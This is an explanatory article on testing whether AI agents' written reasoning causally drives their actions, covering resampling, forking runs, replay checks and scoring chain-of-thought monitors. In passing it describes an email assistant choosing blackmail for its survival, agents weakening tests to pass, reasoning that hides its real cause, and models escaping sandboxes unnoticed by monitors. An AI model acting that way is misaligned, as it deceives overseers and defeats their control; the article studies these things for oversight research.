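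The hint apparently affected many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was in the prompt. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and contrast it with the view that the model picks an answer first and then invents a justification. The transplants support their interpretation, because the copied text could change the answer by itself. This reasoning was functional deliberation, although it did not fully explain why the model chose its answer.

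For a coding agent, the hint might be a misleading comment in the parser's source code. The agent could read the comment at turn 3 and never mention it, but spend ten turns favoring explanations that involve the parser. Testing any one sentence of the agent's reasoning might show almost no effect.

### The True-Thinking Score

*Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* let the model write new text after each change. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* keeps the existing reasoning but changes the numbers in it, then forces an answer. Its True-Thinking Score combines two tests of a step $s$. Both use the probability of $y^*$, the answer the model gives after its full reasoning.

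In the first test, the steps before $s$, called $C$, stay intact, and the experimenter compares the original step with an altered version $s'$. In the second test, the experimenter makes the same comparison after also altering the numbers in all the earlier steps, written $C'$. The score is the average size of the two changes:

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')| + |P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')|\big).$$

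Each alteration adds or subtracts 1, 2 or 3. If the step being tested contains no numbers, the experimenter deletes it.

The second test can detect a step that backs up earlier ones. Suppose a model works out an answer and then confirms it by another method. If the earlier steps are intact, altering the confirmation might reduce the probability of the answer only from 95% to 94%. If the earlier steps are altered, the probability might be 60% with the confirmation intact and 10% with it altered. The score is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 + 0.50)$, or about 0.26. The first test alone would have given 0.01, which would suggest that the step did nothing.

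Most steps score far lower. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems, the average score was about 0.03, with only 6.4% of steps above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Later steps scored higher on average, as expected when the experimenter forces an immediate answer, because they are closer to stating it. Forcing an immediate answer also means the score would probably miss sentence 13 of the binary-digits problem. A low score is therefore good evidence that the model wasn't using the step's numbers at that moment, but weaker evidence that the step was decorative.

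The paper also tests whether the score reflects something inside the model. It takes altered steps that the model had ignored and steers their activations using the average difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. If this makes the model use the altered step, a correct answer should become wrong. That happened in 14% to 60% of cases across three models and three sets of problems, compared with 2% to 22% for a random change of the same size. These figures come from whichever layer gave the strongest effect, but they suggest the score reflects a real difference in how models process steps.

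### Self-corrections that look alike

The paper's title refers to moments when a model seems to stop and check its work. About 12% of these steps scored below 0.005 for the Qwen model, and 21% for a small Nemotron model. In one example, the model had calculated the side of an octagon as about 4.14 inches. It wrote "Wait", recalculated the length more accurately and got 4.14 again. Changing the numbers in that check barely changed its answer.

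So some apparent self-corrections have almost no effect on the answer, but most scored above that very low threshold. The octagon check also had nothing to correct. The second test is meant to account for this by putting mistakes in the earlier steps, but the model then has to answer immediately from text that contradicts itself. It might have resolved the contradiction if it could have continued reasoning.

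In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled a model's reasoning by running 50 continuations from each step and measuring how often they reached its original answer. In one step of a geometry problem, the model suggested that there might be "an error in the problem setup", which didn't change the probability of reaching that answer. In a later step, it suggested an error in the coordinates of point A, which led it to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

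Du and colleagues present the two steps as indistinguishable from the text alone, although the second at least names a place to look. Their broader evidence is stronger. They counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, and few steps qualified. They then asked language models to identify these steps by reading the reasoning. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but scored far below the best that the noise in the measurements would allow. A model trained for the task did fairly well when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but poorly when it ended in a correct one.

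The most dramatic sentence in an agent's log is therefore not necessarily the one that changed what the agent did. However, most of this evidence comes from mathematics. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* found a similar distribution of scores on common-sense questions, and the blackmail scenario involves a practical decision, but neither resembles debugging, where tools supply many of the intermediate results.

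### Thresholds, joint effects and cost

All measures that discard similar sentences depend on the similarity threshold. Bogdan and colleagues set theirs at the median similarity between original and resampled sentences, which discards about half of all continuations regardless of meaning. When the context almost determines the next sentence, as in a calculation, far fewer than half may remain. They warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations remain. The similarity program may also score "the fault is in the cache" and "the fault is not in the cache" as close matches because they share most of their words. An experimenter who resamples turn 14 should read a sample of the discarded continuations, or have another model judge whether they place the fault in the same component as the original sentence.

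Testing one sentence at a time can miss sentences that matter only together, just as deleting repeated notes separately can miss their combined effect. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to a single sentence and measured the effect on later ones. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes that method for leaving out only one sentence at a time. It proposes a model of cause and effect between sentences that can also use the results of other interventions.

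Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for small sets of steps that are together enough for a model to reach the correct answer. They removed steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and kept each removal only if the model still gave the correct answer in at least four of five forced attempts. They also required the remaining text to be reasonably probable for the model. When a ranking based on the model's internal computations set the order of removal, an average of 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and the set of problems. Removing steps in random order left nearly as few, 22% to 33%. Many different sets of steps would probably have been enough, so a step's absence from one set doesn't show that the model ignored it.

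Resampling can fail to find any important sentence even when the model needs its reasoning. Du and colleagues report that when they turned on reasoning in a small Qwen3 model, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But the model still reasons in every continuation from that first step, so its chance of success could also start high because it reliably works out the answer in writing, even if the steps vary. An experimenter needs the no-reasoning arm to distinguish these explanations.

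The number of continuations is a more practical limit. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so resampling one completely, at 100 continuations per sentence, would take about 14,400. Turn 14 of the bug fix has 16 sentences and would need 1,600 continuations just to measure the next action. If every turn were that long, the whole run would need 96,000.

To study how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues used a design that takes less compute. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a resume, continued only once from each sentence, and pooled sentences with similar meanings. For one resume, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined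 the decision. A coding agent's "I'll open the cache file now" may also have little effect on an action that the earlier text has already determined.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes another way to save money: predicting a step's importance from the model's activations. Nikankin and colleagues' probes identified important steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with at most 60% for a language model that read the text and 50% for guessing. Probes could help choose which sentences to resample, but an experimenter first has to use a slower method to label the steps they are trained on.

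Each of these studies resamples the reasoning behind a single answer or response. Even the email agent reads its whole inbox at the start and then writes its replies without seeing what happens next. In the bug fix, an idea the experimenter keeps out of turn 14 may return at turn 20 because a new test result suggests it. Resampling only up to the next action would miss that return and any effect of the original sentence on the 46 turns that follow.

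## Replaying the rest of the task from a saved point

To measure the effect on those 46 turns, an experimenter has to let the agent finish the task many times from turn 14, with its original reasoning in some runs and different reasoning in others. Continuing several runs from one saved point is called forking. Each run edits files and starts programs, so it needs its own copy of the agent's working environment as well as the prompt.

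### A fork at turn 14

The procedure for the bug fix has four steps:

1. Stop the run after the agent has received the result of turn 13 and before it starts reasoning. Save the prompt, the files, the running processes and the state of any random number generators.
2. Make one copy of this saved state for each planned run, and assign the copies to arms.
3. In each copy, insert the reasoning that belongs to the arm and let the agent choose its action. Then let it continue without further changes until it finishes or reaches a turn limit.
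4. Record the action at turn 14, the route (which files the agent opened, in what order, and how many turns it took) and the outcome (whether it fixed the bug).

The basic comparison has two arms, one with the reasoning at turn 14 removed and the other with it kept word for word. The unedited arm is the control, because it goes through the same copying and restarting as the edited one. The original run can't serve as the baseline because it is only one sample. The agent fixed the bug in that run, but it might do so in only 88% of unedited reruns from the same point. Anyone who compared the edited runs with the original would attribute some failures to the edit that would have happened without it.

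Suppose the true rates and averages are these (invented, like the earlier ones for turn 14):

| Measure | Original reasoning | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the cache file at turn 14 | 85% | 10% |
| Opens it by turn 17 | 97% | 90% |
| Average number of turns still needed | 46 | 49 |
| Fixes the bug | 88% | 84% |

The reasoning largely determines the next action, saves about three turns and has little effect on the outcome. With 50 runs per arm, the experimenter would almost certainly detect the change in the next action. But the share of bugs fixed would have to fall from 88% to about 65% for the experimenter to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

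Two more arms can show whether the sentence about the cache has an effect after turn 14 that is separate from the effect of opening the file. In both, the experimenter makes the agent open the cache file at turn 14. One arm keeps the sentence in the prompt, and the other deletes it from turn 15 on. The action at turn 14 is the same in both arms, so a difference in outcome must come from the retained sentence or from chance.

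*AgentRewind* (2026) keeps its two arms comparable while testing a feature that lets an agent go back to an earlier point after repeated failures. Both arms start from identical copies of the failed run's context and workspace, and both agents get the same account of the failure. The only extra text is a statement in one arm that the agent can go back. In a reasoning experiment, a marker such as "reasoning removed" would also add text to only one arm, so it is better to leave it out.

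### Saving and restoring the environment

The experimenter has to restore running processes as well as files. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that some agent frameworks undo file changes with the version-control program Git but don't restore running processes. In the bug fix, the agent might have started a test server at turn 9 that holds cached values in memory. If the experimenter restored the files to their state at turn 13 but left the server as it was at turn 60, the agent could see different test results for a reason unrelated to its reasoning.

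There are three main ways to return to the saved point:

- **Repeat the recorded actions from the start.** In the software tasks that Dong and colleagues tested, this took 14.2 seconds on average. About half of that went to repeating actions, and most of the rest to restarting the agent and reloading its indexes. It works only if the actions have the same results each time. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, the rebuilt state sometimes departed from the saved one because of timing. The experimenters retried up to three times and excluded the cases that still failed, so their results may not apply to tasks that are hard to replay.
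- **Return the recorded results.** The method in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) restarts the system and answers each early call to a model or tool with the stored result, after checking that the call matches the record. At the fork it switches to live calls. The experimenter still has to reset anything the original tools changed outside the system.
- **Take a snapshot.** The software in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves a whole container, including a browser's memory, and starts several branches from one snapshot. Dong and colleagues' system restores files and processes together in 1.86 milliseconds on average.

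That speed matters in training, where agents constantly return to earlier points. In an experiment with 300 runs, even 14.2 seconds per restoration takes only 71 minutes in total, so accuracy matters more than speed.

The experimenter should also insert the recorded text of turns 1 to 13 instead of having the model write it again. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) describes rerunning an interrupted simulation with the same model, prompts and random seeds. The new text differed from the original before the point of interruption, so the researchers replaced the whole run instead of attaching the new ending to the old one.

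Restoring a snapshot also can't undo an email or a payment. If the agent uses outside services, the experimenter needs simulated versions that can be reset to the same state before every run.

### Testing whether a copy behaves like the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about why an agent did something needs this kind of experiment and a replay certificate. The certificate measures how well continuations from the restored state agree with a reference run, using a fixed way of choosing actions. Several earlier studies had forked agents, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported this measurement.

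They demonstrated the need for it in a simulated environment where tool calls failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. A fixed script chose the actions, so the model could not cause any differences. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The copies had the same hash, a short code computed from the saved data, so all the saved data matched. The table shows in how many of the 24 states the continuations differed:

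| Comparison | 5% failure rate | 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies with each other | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copies with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions, with the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Copies with the random stream's position restored, with the live run | 0 | 0 |

The cause was the random number generator, which produces a fixed sequence from a starting number called the seed. The live run had already used part of its sequence when the researchers saved the state, but the snapshot did not record how much. Each copy therefore started the sequence from the beginning and had different tool failures from the live run. The copies agreed with each other because they all had the same error, so agreement among copies does not show that they match the live run.

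Starting every copy from the same seed would not necessarily bias a comparison between two arms, because tools are equally likely to fail in both. But it could make the results look more general than they are. All 50 runs in an arm may have the same early tool failures, so the experiment would measure the effect of the reasoning only under that one pattern. A better design first restores the exact random state to check the copy, then gives each pair of runs, one from each arm, its own seed.

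Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish between reproducing a run exactly and reproducing the range of results it could have had. The bug-fix experiment needs only the range, and exact reproduction may be impossible with a hosted model. When they sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, none of four comparable responses matched. A model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 calls. They did not test whether the random-stream error changes what a model-driven agent does. In their own test, the script repeated failed calls until they worked, so the error never changed the final result, and checking only that result would have missed it.

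Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested replay on 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reran the recorded code and compared the printed output, the database changes and the test results with the originals. All three matched in 42 runs, or in 68 when they reset the random number generator before every interaction. Most of the difference came from text that varied with the expiry times of login tokens. When they ignored the printed output, 66 runs matched without the resets and 70 with them. But an agent that reads the output might react to such variations, so an experimenter can't always ignore them.

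In one case, two reconstructions passed every check but still behaved differently later. Liu and Lu ran the same extra program in both, which logged out and then tried to change a playlist with an older login token. One reconstruction accepted the change, but the other refused it because the logout had cancelled that token. A certificate therefore covers only what the experimenter compared and the kinds of later action they tried.

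### How much a placebo changes the result

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used a placebo for every edit. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, issuing refunds and correcting stock records. The researchers collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed consistently and showed them to 13 other models. Each model chose one step in each run and proposed one replacement action.

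The software rebuilt the state before that step by repeating all earlier actions, and checked that every result matched the record exactly. The original agent then continued five times after the replacement action and five times after its own action, which served as the placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{successes after the edit} - \text{successes after the placebo}}{5}.$$

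Grok 4.7 had the highest score. The agent succeeded in 55.8% of continuations after Grok 4.7's edits, 51.3 percentage points more than after the placebo (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that any one model is better than another.

The placebo results are more useful here. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, although all the recorded runs had failed. At the steps that Grok chose, the placebo rate was only about 4.5%, probably because the placebo there often repeated the decisive mistake. An average success rate for reruns is therefore a poor baseline, and the placebo has to start at the same step as the edit. The rate also depends on the task and the agent. Canale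 and Soulis cite a figure of 6.90% for unguided reruns in *Repair or Resample?*

In one of their examples, an agent issued refunds for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete email. Seven models each rewrote the email, and all five continuations from each rewrite succeeded, compared with one of five from the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the last refund, one step earlier, and none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five from the original refund. This edit may have done harm, but without the placebo it would have looked only useless. Five runs of each version are too few to be sure, because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six.

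These edits changed actions, so they don't show what effect the agent's reasoning had. To test that effect in the bug fix, the experimenter would replace the reasoning in one arm, restore the original reasoning in the other and let the agent choose its action in both. Canale and Soulis also warn that a successful repair doesn't show where a failure began. An agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40 could succeed after a correction at either step. Changing the turn-14 reasoning might make a failed bug fix succeed even if the agent had gone wrong at turn 3.

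### Finding the turn that settled the outcome

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes software for finding the step that caused an agent to fail. It offers five interventions, and after each one the agent continues several times on its own:

| Intervention | Example in the bug fix |
|---|---|
| Redraw a decision | Let the agent decide again at turn 14 with nothing changed |
| Force an action | Make it edit the parser at turn 14 |
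| Replace a tool result | Change the error message from turn 13 |
| Edit the history | Delete the cache sentence before turn 31 |
| Change the model | Have a different model continue from turn 14 |

The software mainly uses redrawing to find the cause of an outcome. It keeps the recorded actions before a turn, lets the agent decide again from there, and compares the new outcomes with the original one. However, redrawing an early turn also redraws every later one. Suppose the agent opens the cache file at turn 14 in 60% of runs and fixes the bug in exactly those runs. If the recorded run succeeded, redrawing turn 14 lowers the success rate from 100% to 60%. Redrawing turn 3 also lowers it to about 60%, because the agent has to make the turn-14 choice again. Turn 3 therefore seems as important as turn 14, although it had no effect on whether the agent fixed the bug.

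Shah's rule is to choose the latest turn whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, redrawing turn 15 leaves the earlier choice in place, so every continuation succeeds and the rule correctly picks turn 14.

The rule works less well if the outcome can still vary late in the task. Suppose 10 of 100 continuations from turn 40 fail because of an unrelated slip. The confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 6% to 17%, so turn 40 would also have a clear effect compared with the recorded success. The rule would then pick turn 40 or a later turn. Comparing continuations from just before and just after turn 14 would be better. Slips at turn 40 can happen in both sets, so a large difference between them would have to come from what the agent did at turn 14.

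### Sharing credit between turns

Testing one turn at a time gives misleading results when a failure requires two mistakes. For such failures, Shah's software can use Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Let $v(S)$ be the failure rate when the agent keeps its original actions at the turns in $S$ and redraws its actions at all other turns. The method adds the turns to $S$ one by one in many random orders. A turn's Shapley value is the average increase in $v(S)$ when that turn is added.

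Shah tested this on a synthetic model with three steps that fails only if the first two both go wrong. The published totals imply that a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time. With neither step fixed, the failure rate is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. It is 0.3 with one fixed at its mistake and 1 with both fixed. Each of the two steps therefore has the value

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.3) = 0.455.$$

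The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the third. Redrawing one step at a time and running forward would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, well above the total of 0.91 to be explained.

This is good evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. But Shah validated the software only on synthetic models. With a real agent, the calculation may fix the action at turn 31 while the agent redraws turn 14. If the new turn 14 leads to different edits, the old action at turn 31 may make no sense. The method also takes a lot of computation. Sharing credit among just three turns of the bug fix requires eight combinations. At 50 runs per combination and about 46 turns per run, that comes to roughly 18,000 turns.

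Redrawing a turn replaces both the reasoning and the action, so a large effect at turn 14 doesn't show which of them mattered. To separate them, the experimenter needs a second fork, after the reasoning and before the action. In the earlier invented numbers, the agent opens the cache file 60% of the time when it writes fresh reasoning, 85% when it starts from the original reasoning, and 100% when the experimenter also keeps the original action. The original reasoning accounts for 25 percentage points of the difference, and the agent's particular choice of action accounts for the other 15. The experimenter could divide the effect on the outcome in the same way, by comparing how often the agent fixes the bug from each of these three points.

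### How quickly forked runs separate

An edited run may soon have little in common with the original. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options, forcing it to choose another. One step later, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28% of pairs. The pages it was on in the two runs had an average word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical sets of words.

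Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the runs were no longer comparable after one step. That may be true for swapping internal activations between the runs, which was their purpose. But their edit forced a different action, which changing a sentence of reasoning may not do. They also don't report a fork without the edit, so it is unclear how much the runs would have diverged anyway on live websites. The average overlap rose to 0.63 and then 0.67 over the next two steps, so the runs did not keep diverging.

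A smaller edit often had no effect on a search agent. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted one document at a time from the search results an agent had read and replayed the rest of its search. They compared how much relevant material the agent's next query found, how many turns it took and how good its final answer was. These measures are similar to the next action, route and outcome in the bug fix. Across 23,322 deletions, the median change was zero on all three.

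Individual searches changed more than the averages show, though. The number of turns had a standard deviation of about one, in searches of at most four turns, and answers improved about as much as they worsened. Some of these changes may have been unrelated to the deleted document, because reruns can differ even when an agent always uses its most probable output, as this one did. Bjarnason and colleagues found this with coding agents.

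After a fork, it therefore makes more sense to compare whole routes and outcomes than single later turns.

### What the replays cost

Forking every turn of the bug fix would be expensive. A continuation from an average turn takes about 30 more turns. With 20 continuations in each of two arms at all 60 turns, that comes to

$$60 \times 20 \times 2 \times 30 = 72{,}000 \text{ turns}.$$

Testing only the next action at first takes much less computation than replaying the rest of the task. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this to test whether a change to an agent's context would improve a decision. They keep the earlier turns fixed and sample only the next action with the original and the edited context. They explain that full reruns take a lot of computation and are hard to interpret, because later turns may differ for unrelated reasons.

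For the bug fix, screening all 60 turns with 20 draws per arm takes $60 \times 20 \times 2 = 2{,}400$ model calls. Suppose this points to turns 14, 31 and 45. There are 46, 29 and 15 turns after them, so 50 full runs in each of two arms take another

$$(46 + 29 + 15) \times 50 \times 2 = 9{,}000 \text{ turns}.$$

The total is about 11,400 turns, less than a sixth of the number needed to fork every turn, and the three selected turns get more than twice as many runs. Each extra arm, such as one with fresh reasoning, would add 4,500 turns.

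Even this may take too much compute with the most capable models. Canale and Soulis used small models as their agents, partly because a frontier model would have needed 10 to 100 times as much compute per intervention. The number of turns is only a rough measure of the compute needed, because later turns have longer prompts.

Screening can miss turns that matter. With 20 draws per arm, it reliably detects only large shifts, such as from 20% to 60%. It also can't detect reasoning that leaves the next action unchanged but affects a later one, as the cache sentence might at turn 31. The experimenter should also replay a few turns that show no immediate effect, including some where the agent wrote down a conclusion it might use again.

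## What the results imply for monitoring agents through their reasoning

Forking at turn 14 can show how much the cache sentence changed the rest of the bug fix. People who oversee agents usually need the reasoning for a different purpose, which is to learn what an agent is about to do early enough to stop it if necessary. A monitor is a person or model that reads an agent's reasoning, its actions or both to detect unwanted behaviour. Developers now typically use one AI agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its companion piece, *Technical primer* (2026), lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitors should detect.

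Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can infer a given property of an agent's behaviour from what it reads. The agent's reasoning can score well on this measure without affecting its actions, or affect them and still score poorly.

### Influence and disclosure

The four combinations might look like this in the bug fix:

| | Tells the reader what they need to know | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
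| **Changes the action** | The agent writes that the fault is in the cache, and this makes it switch from the parser | A misleading comment in the source code leads the agent to argue for a parser bug for ten turns, without ever mentioning the comment |
| **Doesn't change the action** | The agent writes "I'll relax this test so it passes", which it would have done anyway | The agent writes "Let me think about this carefully" and opens the file named in the error message |

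Decorative narration can therefore be very useful to a monitor. Suppose the agent weakens a test in 40 of 100 runs whether or not an experimenter removes its reasoning, and when the reasoning is left in, it announces this beforehand in 36 of the 40. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch 90% of the cases. It can catch them before the test is changed, because the harness can hold back the tool call until the monitor has read the text before it. The maze agent's preferred move had usually settled well before it stated its final choice, but it still stated the choice before moving. The email assistant's statements about survival hardly affected whether it chose blackmail, but anyone who read one would have had good reason to check its emails before they went out.

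Reasoning that influences an agent's actions can also omit its real cause, as the experiments with unmentioned hints showed. In the file-lock swaps, reasoning taken from another history controlled the agent's moves but gave the wrong lock status. A monitor reading that reasoning could have predicted the move but would have been misled about whether the move broke the rule.

Monitorability depends on which property the monitor is looking for. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work at OpenAI in distinguishing three kinds of property: what influenced the agent, which steps it took, and what kind of result it produced. In the example with the misleading comment, a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the agent is working on the parser, but not why.

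### The argument from necessity

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading models' reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) gives two reasons to expect the reasoning to be informative. A model may need to write its reasoning to complete the task, or it may tend to disclose its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

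The first reason seems more dependable, because it doesn't rely on the model's habits. If a harmful plan takes more steps than the model can work through without writing, parts of it should appear in the text, where a monitor can find them.

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model's reasoning can be monitored when the model needs it to do the task. They pointed out that earlier failures of monitoring came from tasks the model could do without reasoning, so the text might only have rationalised an answer the model already had. In their experiments, monitors were harder for models to evade when the task required written computation.

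However, an agent may need its reasoning for the task as a whole without needing it for the part that the monitor cares about. Bürger and colleagues separate four levels of necessity. Suppose the monitor is trying to tell whether the misleading comment influenced the agent's choice of file:

- **Level 0:** The agent may be able to choose the file without reasoning.
- **Level 1:** It has to work through the test results in writing to reach its choice. The comment can still have a separate influence, for instance by tipping the balance between the last two suspects.
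- **Level 2:** The comment can affect the choice only through the written work, perhaps by slightly changing which test results the agent considers important.
- **Level 3:** The agent has to spend several consecutive steps mainly on the comment, for instance to work out whether it still describes the current code.

Each level includes the conditions of the ones before it. Bürger and colleagues found that monitoring can fail even when the model needs its reasoning to reach the answer. They expect reasoning to become monitorable at level 3 if the model has to spend enough steps on the property, but this is still a hypothesis.

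Their test for level 1 requires the model to give the answer in question less than 1% of the time without reasoning ($P_{\text{none}} < 0.01$). The cache passage in the invented example had a very large effect but would fail this test, because the agent opened the cache file 10% of the time without reasoning.

Many harmful actions would not pass this test. Deleting a customer's data takes one short command, and an agent might do it without any reasoning. The argument from necessity applies best to harmful plans that take a lot of working out, such as those that depend on combining facts from several systems.

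The evidence on difficulty is mixed too. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, models became less likely to disclose their reasoning spontaneously after training that changed only its style, but side tasks that required a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor, which supports the argument. However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports lower monitorability on harder tasks, so finding out whether difficulty helps in a particular case requires measuring it.

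### How researchers score monitorability

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released data and code for a scoring method that the same group at OpenAI had proposed in December 2025. The method combines a monitor's sensitivity (how often it flags runs that have the property being monitored) with its specificity (how often it doesn't flag runs that lack the property).

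Suppose the property is whether the agent weakened a test instead of fixing the bug. The monitor flags 80 of 100 runs in which it did and 10 of 100 in which it didn't. Sensitivity is 0.8, specificity is 0.9, and their geometric mean is

$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.85.$$

A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The geometric mean of the two is 0, while their ordinary average is 0.5. Guan and colleagues use the square of the geometric mean, called g-mean², which is the product of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.72.

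Scoring is harder when the property is what influenced the agent. An experimenter can add the misleading comment to the parser in some runs and leave it out of others, but the agent would sometimes have edited the parser anyway. A monitor shouldn't lose points for failing to blame the comment in those runs. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, explain how the scoring method corrects for this. Let $p_1$ be the rate of the outcome with the comment and $p_0$ the rate without it. Among the runs that have both the comment and the outcome, the comment must have caused at least the share

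$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

If the monitor flags a share $s$ of those runs, its corrected sensitivity is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{s}{R}\right).$$

Suppose the agent edits the parser first in 60 of 100 runs with the comment and 24 of 100 without it (invented numbers). $R$ is then $0.36/0.60 = 0.6$, so the comment caused at least 36 of the 60 edits. The monitor finds signs of the comment's influence in the reasoning from 27 of those 60 runs, so $s$ is 0.45 and the corrected sensitivity is $0.45/0.6 = 0.75$.

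The full score multiplies this by the geometric mean of two specificities. One is measured on runs with the comment in which the outcome did not occur, and the other on runs without the comment. If the monitor wrongly flags 4 of 40 runs in the first group and 10 of 100 in the second, both specificities are 0.9 and the score is $0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.675$.

The correction is generous, because it assumes that all 27 flagged runs were among the 36 that the comment caused. Fu and colleagues show that the corrected sensitivity is only an upper limit on the monitor's real success rate. In the worst case, the monitor flagged all 24 runs in which the agent would have edited the parser anyway, and only 3 of the 36 that mattered. The lower limit is

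$$\max\left(0, \frac{s + R - 1}{R}\right) = \frac{0.45 + 0.6 - 1}{0.6} \approx 0.08.$$

So the monitor caught between 8% and 75% of the edits caused by the comment. More runs would not narrow this range, but choosing a test outcome that the agent almost never produces without the comment would. If the agent edited the parser first in only 3 of 100 runs without the comment, $R$ would be 0.95 and the limits would be about 42% and 47%.

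Small samples can also lower a monitor's score unfairly. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran models four times on each version of a question and scored only questions on which adding a hint seemed to raise the rate of the outcome. If the outcome occurs half the time and the hint has no effect, chance alone would make the hint look effective on 36% of such questions with that many runs. The monitor would then lose points for failing to report an influence that didn't exist. Guan and colleagues' code includes a filter based on cross-fitting, which generally means choosing cases with one part of the data and scoring them with another.

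### Evidence that newer models are harder to monitor

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) to describe how oversight could become harder as AI develops. AISI then tracked the properties that support monitoring when it tested frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

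A Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from three kinds of test:

- **Reasoning without writing.** Researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes.
- **Control over the reasoning.** Researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still found it hard to keep up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.
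- **Escaping a sandbox.** Researchers told models to get out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, reached 32%.

The sandbox figures leave out runs in which the model refused, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. AISI also tested a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. These results suggest that monitors can't simply rely on actions if reasoning becomes less informative, but they don't show how well a monitor would have done by reading the reasoning.

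The test of control over reasoning doesn't show how often models leave things out without being told to. The mathematics result is probably the most important for judging whether reasoning influences actions, because it measures what a model can do without written reasoning. Deciding which file to open after reading an error message is usually much easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so we should expect more of the reasoning in ordinary coding tasks to have no effect on what models like GPT-6 Astra do, although they may still disclose their plans in it.

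OpenAI looked for the causes of such changes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November. The study examined two proxies for monitorability, reasoning without writing and control over the written reasoning. It compared the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data that models had generated. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how badly it does so. If the model gives the $N$ tokens of a text the probabilities $q_1, \ldots, q_N$, its perplexity is

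$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i\right).$$

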